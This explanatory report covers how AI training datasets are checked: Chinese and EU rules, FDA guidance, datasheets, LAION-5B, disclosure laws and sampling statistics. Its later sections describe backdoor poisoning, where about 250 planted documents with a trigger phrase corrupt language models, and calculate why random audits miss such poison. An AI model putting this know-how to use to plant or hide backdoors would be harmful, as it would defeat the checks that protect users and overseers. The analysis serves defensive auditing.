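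Developers must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behavior. Data poisoning can plant them. A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers data for pre-training (the first stage of training) and fine-tuning. The 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists poisoning among the risks, but none of its rules for collecting, processing or using data mentions poisoning by name. Most of them concern record-keeping and prohibited content. For example, every sample must carry a note of its source, including the model version if an AI model generated it. China issued the final text in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy by that November.

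The practical effect of these rules is uncertain. CSET considers it unclear whether Chinese authorities can enforce the stricter ones, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models there.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring and law enforcement. The Act exempts military systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the one behind the chat assistant, and requires disclosures about training data rather than a quality check.

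The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended to July 2026, requires the training, validation and test datasets of a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for harmful biases, document their assumptions about what the data measure, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. These criteria resemble those of the engineering proposals, including the link to an intended use, but they set no numerical thresholds, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a dataset with 3 percent wrong labels complies.

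Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies regulating data by its effect on a system's behavior. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it describes high-quality data as vital to ensuring that a high-risk system "performs as intended and safely" and does not become a source of discrimination. The recital also allows developers to use third parties that offer certified compliance services, including verification of data governance and dataset integrity. This is the closest the Act comes to accrediting a dataset. But developers may rely on such a service only to the extent that the data meet the Act's requirements, so a certificate does not replace those requirements.

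The Act also offers one easier way to show compliance. Suppose a highway agency used the vehicle classifier as a safety component in managing road traffic, which is one of the listed high-risk purposes. Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which the system will work. According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, officials must presume that a system meets this requirement if the developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. The presumption is close to circular, because it treats data that reflect the setting as taking the setting into account. It doesn't cover wrong labels, which fall under Article 10(3), or the system's accuracy and robustness, which fall under Article 15.

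Under Article 43, developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed purposes. An outside "notified body" assesses some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Annex VII, which sets out one form of outside review, gives the notified body access to the training, validation and test datasets. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again, even if the system performed well in tests.

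The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. According to the preamble to the amendments, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become a heavier burden than expected partly because technical standards were late.

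### The missing dataset standard

The standards would provide the measurements for Article 10's requirements. A developer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard for datasets, prEN 18284, is supposed to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters hoped to send the standard to the Commission by June 15, before opening it to public comment. In July, Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still showed the standard as under development. By October, the only harmonised standard published was one on quality management, according to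 the European Parliament.

*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by Davenport, who leads the working group, outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. The draft had chapters on raw data, annotations, release, and maintenance up to a dataset's retirement. The sections on raw data and annotations each had a heading on poisoning, with cross-references to the cybersecurity standard. The last chapter included the "semantic independence" of test data, which presumably rules out near-copies of training examples, as ISO's road-vehicle specification does. The same committee is drafting other standards for testing models, including one on evaluating computer vision systems, so a developer that met the dataset standard would still have to deal with those.

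ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, is already available but does not fill the gap. Part 2 provides a data quality model and measures (Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, but its scope excludes any "detailed process, methods or metrics" (quoted in Genorma, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*). An organization could therefore satisfy part 3 by running a sound process, whatever error rate it decided to accept. In November 2026 a Chinese standards official said that EU bodies had adopted part 4, which covers organizing data-quality work. The official called it an important reference for assessing AI compliance (*Beijing News*, 2026). Adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring the legal presumption.

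### Labels for health datasets

The European Health Data Space, an EU law, opens hospital records, registries and similar data to researchers and companies for secondary uses, including training AI. Article 78 creates a "data quality and utility label" for these datasets. Data holders must label datasets produced with public funding, and may label others. The label covers documentation, technical quality, quality management, coverage of the population, access arrangements, and changes to the data.

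An EU-funded project called QUANTUM is working out how to fill in such a label. CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*, the project's report for the period to June 2025, describes how stakeholders agreed on the dimensions to measure, with metrics and thresholds. A small pilot of the first labelling tool led to a revised label, which a larger group of data holders then began to test. This work showed that the tool could operate and where it needed improvement. Neither pilot was designed to test whether models trained on highly rated data behave better.

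The ratings may also be hard to compare. *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling* (2026), a study from the same project, surveyed 27 institutions in 13 European countries and found that they used a wide mix of in-house software, open-source tools, commercial products and manual procedures. The study also identified 66 tools for assessing health data, about half of them specific to one type of data, such as medical images, and concluded that Europe needs a common self-assessment tool. But QUANTUM's tool has holders assess their datasets "using your own practices", so two hospitals could give the same rating for accuracy after quite different checks.

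A label of this kind is closer to a nutrition label than to accreditation, because it helps developers choose among datasets but nobody decides whether the data are acceptable for a stated use. The developer of a model that reads chest X-rays would see the same label as the developer of one that predicts hospital costs, and each would have to work out what it meant for their purpose.

### The FDA's credibility framework

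The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used to discover drugs.

The procedure has seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, then defines the model's context of use, which covers what the model will do and how people will use its output alongside other evidence. Next it assesses the risk, writes a plan for showing that the output is credible, carries out the plan and documents the results. Finally, it determines whether the model is adequate for that context of use. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with it early so that the two can agree on how much evidence is enough.

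Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model identifies low-risk trial participants who can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because the decision relies on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full vials are on a production line. The risk is lower because the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently before releasing the batch.

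Data must be "fit for use", which the FDA defines as relevant and reliable. Relevant data contain the key information and enough representative patients or manufacturing records. Reliable data are accurate, complete and traceable. The company must also test the model on data independent of those used to develop it. If the results fall short, it can bring in other evidence to rely less on the model, add development data, add risk controls, change the modeling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use. These options resemble DoD's accreditation with limitations or modifications.

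The context of use and the two-part assessment of risk come from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging simulations of medical devices. The FDA's 2023 guidance on device simulations is built around the same ideas, but it covers only models based on physics or other first principles and excludes machine learning. The 2025 draft applies the procedure to machine learning. The parts about decisions and consequences transfer easily, because a wrong answer affects a patient in much the same way whether it came from an equation or a trained model. But a trained model doesn't have physical laws to support its results, so the assessment has to rely more on independent test data.

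### What independent review adds

In all four regimes, an organization with an interest in the result does most of the work on the data. This makes sense because the developer or data holder knows how the data were produced, can avoid collecting bad data, and may hold patient records that outsiders have no right to see.

These checks leave a lot to the developer's discretion. Under China's rules, a developer decides how to sample a source and which borderline pages to count as unacceptable. Under the AI Act, it decides what "sufficiently representative" means for its product. A developer under pressure to release a model can make each of these choices in its own favor without recording anything false.

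The best evidence on how much auditor independence helps comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Counting unacceptable pages in a dataset involves more judgment than reading an instrument, which if anything leaves more room for favorable reporting. The experiment suggests that hiring an outside firm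 to audit a dataset isn't enough if the developer selects and pays it.

The strength of a review also depends on what the reviewer examines. Under Appendix B of the Chinese standard, assessors check the 5 percent limit on sources by looking at the percentages in at least a tenth of the developer's own assessment records, which will look fine even if the developer counted leniently. For the filtering requirement, assessors draw their own 4,000 items and judge them afresh, which could expose lenient counting. The health data law falls in between. The data holder applies the label, and the public body that grants access to the data must investigate when it has reason to think the label is wrong, and revoke it if necessary, so this check depends on someone noticing a problem first.

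Independent inspection is less useful for finding faults that nobody thought to look for. An outside inspector working from the same list of requirements as the developer would also miss the scratched lens on the vehicle classifier's drone, as the developer did. A reviewer could help by adding requirements to the list, but that takes knowledge of the field as well as independence from the developer.

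### Does any regime let a data check replace a test of the model?

None of the four accepts evidence about training data in place of testing the model. The AI Act comes closest, because it presumes that a system whose data reflect its setting of use meets another of the Act's requirements, but that requirement is also about data. Article 9 still requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. China and the FDA also require tests of model outputs, and the health label involves no model to test.

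Neither China nor the EU lets good outputs excuse bad training data, even though testing a model directly predicts its behavior better than checking its data does. Part of the explanation is that many data rules protect people other than the model's users. A patient who never consented to the use of her records has a complaint even if the model trained on them works perfectly. The other part is that tests are incomplete. A thousand test questions will miss some of what a model might do, and removing terrorist manuals from its training data may reduce problems that none of the questions reveal.

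That second reason assumes that clean data are weak, general evidence about behavior, but none of the regimes specifies how much that evidence should count. A Chinese developer whose data are 99.9 percent acceptable faces the same 90 percent output test as one whose data barely reached 96 percent. The FDA adjusts how much evidence it asks for, but based on how much depends on the model and how bad a mistake would be.

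## What do datasheets and other dataset documents establish?

A datasheet is a structured document in which a dataset's creators describe its origin, contents, intended uses and limits. Inspectors need these documents because they can't check a dataset without knowing what it is supposed to contain. By itself, a datasheet shows only what the creators chose to write. They often leave out what an official deciding whether to approve the dataset would most want to know, such as which uses to avoid. California and the EU now require public summaries of some training data, but the first summaries have been too vague to support conclusions about a model.

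### The questions in a datasheet

The idea comes from Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They borrowed it from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow a dataset from its purpose through collection and labeling to maintenance. They include:

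- Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and how did the creators check that it is representative?
- Does it contain errors, noise or redundancies?
- Who collected the data, and what were they paid?
- Did the people who appear in the data consent to its use?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset?
- Will older versions remain available?

Gebru and her coauthors want creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also oppose automating the answers, because much of the benefit is supposed to come from thinking about them. For the vehicle classifier, someone would have to write down which drones took which photographs. The team might then notice that a single drone took every picture of an armored vehicle.

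*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the questions cover maintenance in general but not the security of the dataset. A team could answer all of them without mentioning data poisoning.

Later formats are shorter or easier for software to read. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main ones. A data nutrition label breaks the information into modules so that a reader can spot problems at a glance. Data cards focus on what users need to know to deploy the dataset responsibly. Croissant is a machine-readable format, and its responsible-AI extension has standard fields for labeling, safety, fairness and legal compliance. Software can confirm that a Croissant file's fields follow the format, but it can't tell from the file whether a photograph labeled "bus" shows a bus.

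### Describing, checking and deciding

Describing a dataset, checking the description and deciding that the data are fit for a use are separate tasks, so a completed document is not an approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet. The rule is sensible for record-keeping, but a dataset with an inaccurate datasheet would satisfy it. These hypothetical entries for the vehicle classifier show how the three tasks differ.

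| What the creators write | What a check finds | What an official decides |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 percent of labels are wrong | Inspectors relabel a random sample and estimate 3 percent | Acceptable for counting traffic, but not for choosing targets |
| All photographs date from June to August | A program reads the dates and confirms it | Acceptable for a summer system, but not for a winter one |
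| Armored vehicles appear on four kinds of ground | Nearly all are on gravel, with a handful on the other three | The creators must collect more photographs |

The second entry is accurate, but the official still reaches opposite decisions for two uses. The third is also accurate, but it is misleading, and someone would discover this only by counting.

Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". After lawyers reviewed a draft, the researchers also dropped questions that asked outright whether a dataset complied with regulations, and asked for relevant facts instead.

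A capacitor's datasheet reports test results, and international standards specify how to run the tests. Dataset creators adopted the datasheet format without an equivalent set of tests, which weakens the comparison with electronics. The European standard that might supply some of these tests is still a draft.

Food labeling, another common model for AI transparency, shows how inaccurate published descriptions can be when nobody checks them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that when the FDA randomly sampled products in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible for food labels later stopped using random sampling to verify them.

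Mbodji and colleagues propose adding the missing checks through a "Confidence Card," which would cover one property of one version of a dataset, such as whether the programs in it can be built. A fixed version of a checking program would examine items selected with a public random seed, so other people could rerun the check. So far this is a research plan. When the team looked at the documents for five well-known code datasets, only one addressed whether the code could be built. Even with a Confidence Card, someone else would have to decide whether the dataset suits a particular use. The check's sponsor chooses the tolerated error rate, which may be acceptable for one use but too high for another.

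### What creators leave out

In the largest study of dataset cards, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined the 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, in March 2023. Only 7,433 (31 percent) had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads.

Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent of cards for datasets with no downloads. But the section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up only 2.1 percent of the words in the top 100 cards. (The paper's discussion section gives a similar figure as the share of cards that have this section, which doesn't fit the 86 percent.) Five people rated 150 cards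 on a five-point scale, giving an average of 2.92 for describing the dataset and 1.14 for guidance on using it.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023, found a similar pattern in 100 popular datasets from four repositories. They looked only at the web page where users download the data. Of those pages, 62 percent listed recommended uses, but only 2 percent listed uses to avoid. Only 19 percent gave the period in which the data were collected, and none explained what happens to older versions. An accreditation covers one version for one use, so officials working from these pages would often lack the facts needed to define what they were approving.

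More recent audits suggest that the gaps persist, though they measure different things. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of what went into models on the platform. Only 39 percent of the inventories included any information about datasets, and many of the descriptions they did include had little meaningful content. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) again found that popular datasets have more complete cards. It also found that datasets labeled by crowdworkers tend to have less complete cards, although readers would especially want to know how a large, loosely supervised group had decided on the labels.

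All these studies measured whether people had filled in the documents, but none compared the documents with the data, so they can't show how often a complete document is wrong.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B's creators were frank about its risks, but their documentation still missed a grave problem. LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Its researchers called the collection uncurated, warned that links might lead to disturbing content and advised against using it for finished commercial products. In the datasheet, published later that year, they said that models trained on the data as it stood should not be put into production. These warnings were not binding, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of the dataset.

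In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the dataset that he suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material. He found them partly by using databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and outside organizations confirmed many of them. The suspected entries amounted to about one in 1.8 million, so someone browsing the dataset was unlikely to find one. A general warning about disturbing content was true, but users could not learn from it that the dataset led to illegal images, or where they were.

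LAION withdrew LAION-5B and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations. Claims about the reissue's contents are better supported than those about the original, because outsiders supplied the lists for a specific check. But matching against lists can find only material that someone has already identified, and the reissue did not change models trained on the original.

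### What AI companies disclose

Companies that train large models usually keep their datasets private, so outsiders depend on what those companies choose or are required to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes in the scoring, since 55 questions were new and others were stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released.

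Training data was one of the least transparent subjects. The index has 34 questions about the resources used to build a model, 20 of them about data. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on these 34 questions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three. IBM scored all 34, so a willing company can answer them fully. Companies earn points for disclosure regardless of the quality of their data, so a detailed description of poor filtering could still earn a point.

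Models that anyone can download are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that released its model with its data and training code.

California's AB 2013 has required some disclosure since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI, so it would apply to the chat assistant but not to the vehicle classifier. For systems released since January 2022, developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training data that covers 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). These include the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned the data,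 and any use of synthetic data. Developers must update the summary when they substantially modify a system. Systems used solely for national security or defense are exempt, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own, according to Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Shen and colleagues trace some of the vagueness to lobbying. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets, and legislators weakened that requirement after critics objected that the bill was unworkable and threatened trade secrets. The state would probably have to enforce the law through a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

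The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template has separate parts for public datasets, licensed data, web scraping, user data and synthetic data. Developers must also list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10 percent, but need not list individual pages or works. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

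Early compliance has been thin. In its short California disclosure, OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for products ranging from advertising to its Gemini models, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data, but still too vague to protect copyright or personal information. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026).

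Nobody could tell from a disclosure like OpenAI's whether the chat assistant's fine-tuning dataset contained instructions for making nerve agents. Shen and colleagues argue that even judging how representative a dataset is requires a large random sample or the whole dataset, and the two laws give the public neither. They also consider such disclosures extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone, though cryptographic methods might eventually help. xAI's worry about competitors is a stronger reason to keep some details from the public than from an inspector bound to secrecy, so accreditation might cover data that public disclosure can't.

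Orr thinks more detailed lists of contents wouldn't be enough either. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions and then document those decisions as a tidy sequence, which hides the choices that someone might have contested. This matters most for accreditation when the reason for a decision affects what an inspector can infer from it. If the chat assistant's developer removed a website because its text was garbled, an inspector might look for other garbled sites, but removing it after a legal complaint would reveal nothing about the quality of the remaining text.

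### Do datasheets change what developers do?

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working on a task that involved a deliberately problematic dataset. The eleven who also received a datasheet raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and did not measure whether the engineers built better models.

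Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions for use from cards that had them, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85 percent. This is weak evidence that instructions attract users, because people may write better instructions for datasets that are already popular. It is even weaker evidence about whether users choose data that suit their purpose.

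Writing a datasheet can also reveal problems in the data. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) cites BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train early language models. Researchers who documented it after the fact found duplicated books, copyright problems and biases that nobody had flagged. They found these by examining the data, so teams that fill in a form from memory might learn much less. According to *Right the docs* (2023), a study at Microsoft found documentation practices to be "largely ad-hoc and myopic".

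Defenders of datasheets can fairly reply that most of these criticisms hold them to a standard they were never meant to meet. Gebru and her coauthors wanted to help creators reflect on their datasets and help users choose among them. They acknowledged that creators can't foresee every use and that datasheets don't completely solve bias or harm. Datasheets therefore haven't failed just because a model trained on a documented dataset behaves badly, but the reply doesn't justify a registry or regulator treating a completed form as evidence of quality.

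Even an accurate datasheet would leave out much of what determines a model's behavior. Shen and colleagues call a representative dataset "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, partly because developers can give some examples more weight during training. Two teams could train vehicle classifiers on the same photographs with the same datasheet, but only one might give extra weight to the rare pictures of school buses. Like the Pentagon's data cards, the datasheet could still help testers decide where to look for failures.

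## What can inspecting a sample prove about a whole dataset?

Inspectors usually check a dataset's description against a sample, because few teams can read hundreds of thousands of items. A random sample works well for estimating how common a fault is. A few hundred photographs can show that at most 1 percent of the vehicle classifier's labels are wrong, almost regardless of the dataset's size. But a sample is poor evidence that something is absent, such as instructions for making nerve agents in the chat assistant's fine-tuning dataset. In both cases, the result depends on whether the person or program checking the sample can recognize a fault.

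### The rule of three

Suppose inspectors draw n photographs at random and find every label correct. If the true share of wrong labels were p, the chance of drawing n correct ones would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If all 300 photographs in a sample are labeled correctly, the bound is 1 percent, because a dataset with a higher error rate would produce such a sample less than 5 percent of the time. Drug-safety reviewers use the same rule when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

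A dataset with 0.5 percent wrong labels meets the 1 percent requirement, however, but would pass a 300-item test that allows no errors only 22 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore usually draw more items and tolerate some faults. China's standard passes a manual sample of 4,000 items with up to 160 unacceptable ones. At exactly 160, the 95 percent interval for the whole dataset runs from about 3.4 to 4.6 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes, including checking China's 5 percent limit on sources. If all 4,000 items were acceptable, the upper bound on the unacceptable share would be 0.075 percent, so a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 conversations could still contain about 75 bad ones.

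### How SIEVE turns a sample into a certificate

Mbodji and colleagues propose a certificate, the Confidence Card, that would use this kind of arithmetic. Their framework, SIEVE, is for datasets of code, but the statistics would also work for photographs or conversations. The checking program must always give the same yes-or-no answer for the same item. The sponsor submits the dataset with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sets a tolerance (the highest acceptable violation rate) and a risk of error, such as 5 percent.

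The system fixes the random seed that selects the items only after that, because a sponsor who knew the seed in advance could clean just the items in the sample. Validators run the checks, arbiters repeat them, and a public log records the results. A sponsor could still submit slightly altered versions until a sample happened to pass. The log would show the earlier attempts, but someone would have to look for them.

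Inspectors often check a batch, look at the result and then decide whether to continue. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Suppose exactly 1 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong, and inspectors will pass it if they find no errors in a random sample of 300 photographs. The dataset has about a 5 percent chance of passing on one sample. If inspectors may draw a fresh sample after each failure, up to ten in all, that chance rises to about 40 percent.

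SIEVE's remedy is a confidence sequence, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define as a series of confidence intervals that is valid at all times at once. Inspectors can look after every item and stop whenever they like. Let t be the number of items checked so far, p̂ the share of them with a violation, and δ the accepted risk of error. The upper limit is the value of u above p̂ at which

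t × [p̂ ln(p̂/u) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − u))] = ln(2 log₂(2t)/δ)

The left side measures how badly the observed share fits a true rate of u. The right side is how much misfit is needed to rule u out, and it grows slowly with t to account for checking the results repeatedly. The lower limit is the solution below p̂. The card reads CLEAN when the upper limit is at or below the tolerance, DIRTY when the lower limit is at or above it, and PENDING otherwise.

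Mbodji and colleagues illustrate this with 7 violations in 2,500 items, a tolerance of 0.5 percent and a 5 percent risk. They report an interval of 0.13 to 0.48 percent and conclude that the dataset is CLEAN, but their own formula gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.83 percent. The formula rules out a rate u only when its left side reaches its right side, which is ln(2 × 12.29/0.05), or about 6.2. At u = 0.48 percent the left side is only about 1.2, and it does not reach 6.2 until u is about 0.83 percent. Because the corrected interval includes the 0.5 percent tolerance, the card should read PENDING.

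The printed limits may be placeholders. The rough textbook formula (the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors) gives an upper limit of 0.49 percent, which is close to the printed one, and a lower limit of 0.07 percent, which doesn't match. The formula is also unreliable with so few violations. An exact interval for a sample size fixed in advance has an upper limit of 0.58 percent, so the dataset would miss the tolerance even without an allowance for repeated looks at the data. This slip in an example doesn't undermine the idea of the card, but it shows why outsiders should be able to recompute a certificate.

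It also shows that being able to stop at any time requires a larger sample. If violations kept turning up at the same rate, the inspectors would need about 11,000 items to reach CLEAN, compared with about 4,000 if they had fixed the sample size in advance. Part of this difference is avoidable, because SIEVE's formula treats the dataset as infinite. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives versions for finite datasets where no item is drawn twice. These help most when the sample is a large part of the dataset.

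*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes a similar procedure for financial auditors. It estimates the misstated fraction as an interval, and auditors choose the interval's maximum width and the probability that it contains the true fraction. They can give some entries a higher chance of being drawn and correct for this in the calculation. Dataset inspectors could do the same for rare examples, such as the classifier's pictures of school buses.

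### Why rare contents escape

A low violation rate is reassuring only if a few violations do little harm, which isn't always true of data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with model size. About 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. In fine-tuning experiments that increased the clean data a hundredfold, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

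An auditor would have to read about 1.84 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. This estimate assumes that the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, so their corpus would have held roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who reads a random share f of them misses all 250 with probability (1 − f)^250, which falls to 5 percent when f ≈ 1.2 percent. At a minute per document, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to read that share. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have about 1 chance in 155 of including even one poisoned document.

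The share that inspectors must read depends on the number of bad documents, not on the size of the corpus, so a corpus ten times larger with the same number of bad documents would need a sample of more than 18 million. LAION-5B had 3,226 suspected abuse images among 5.85 billion entries, for which the same calculation gives a sample of about 5.4 million. If a single conversation in the assistant's fine-tuning dataset explained how to make a nerve agent, inspectors would have to read 95 percent of the dataset for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

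Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened one. Their result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product. It does rule out the argument that a fault affecting one document in 600,000 must be too rare to matter, at least for ordinary training. (Some special training methods come with guarantees against a limited number of poisoned examples.)

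### When the checker is wrong

These calculations assume that the checker is right about every item. Suppose 1 percent of the classifier's labels are wrong and inspectors notice two thirds of the wrong ones. Their estimate will settle at 0.67 percent however many photographs they examine. If they also mistakenly reject 1 percent of the correct labels, it will settle near 1.7 percent, and a dataset that meets the requirement will seem to fail. DoD calls this systematic uncertainty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise says that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

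Studies of mislabeled data show how often checkers can be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten well-known datasets with confident learning, a method that flags a label when a trained model's predictions conflict with it. Online workers then reviewed the flagged items and confirmed an average of 51 percent as errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten datasets. This is a minimum because nobody reviewed the unflagged items.

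In newer studies, people inspected every item. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) annotated from scratch the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares these new labels with those of an earlier effort. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that seven student volunteers spent about two years reading all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset of documents from tobacco lawsuits.

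| Dataset | How the labels were checked | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A program flagged labels and people reviewed only those | 5.8% |
| ImageNet | People annotated every image from scratch | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | People accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed | 15.7% |
| Tobacco documents, test pages | A program estimated the rate alone | 2.0–6.0%, depending on the model |
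| Tobacco documents, test pages | People read every page | 11.8%, including unsure cases |

Confident learning did badly on the tobacco documents because it relied on models trained on the same faulty labels. About 31 percent of the pages labeled "letter" were wrong, and most of those with a clear correction were memos. A model trained on such pages learns to label memos as letters, so its predictions tend to match the wrong labels. Confident learning found at most 23 percent of the wrong labels, and it found the fewest when it used the most accurate of the eleven models. This matters for accreditation because a developer would be tempted to check a dataset with a model trained on it.

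People are better checkers, but they disagree. The two sets of human labels for ImageNet matched on only 86 percent of the images. This is partly because whether a label is wrong depends on the labeling rules. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they abandoned an early rule to mark every visible object because the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The tobacco dataset had no published definitions of its categories until Larson and Leach wrote some. An inspector who certifies that 1 percent of labels are wrong should therefore state the rules used to judge them.

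Larson and Leach also compared a sample with a full count. In their earlier sample of 1,000 training documents from each of 16 categories, the error rate was 8.1 percent, not counting pages that fit several categories. Their full review of the training documents found a rate of 9.0 percent, a larger difference than chance would explain. They suspect that reviewers notice some errors only after reading many similar pages. Still, the difference is small, and the sample would have been accurate enough for most decisions.

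### Screening everything

One response to the limits of sampling is to have software check every item, as developers of large models already do for some kinds of content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing duplicates and filtering the pretraining corpus for personal data and sexual content. It describes detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

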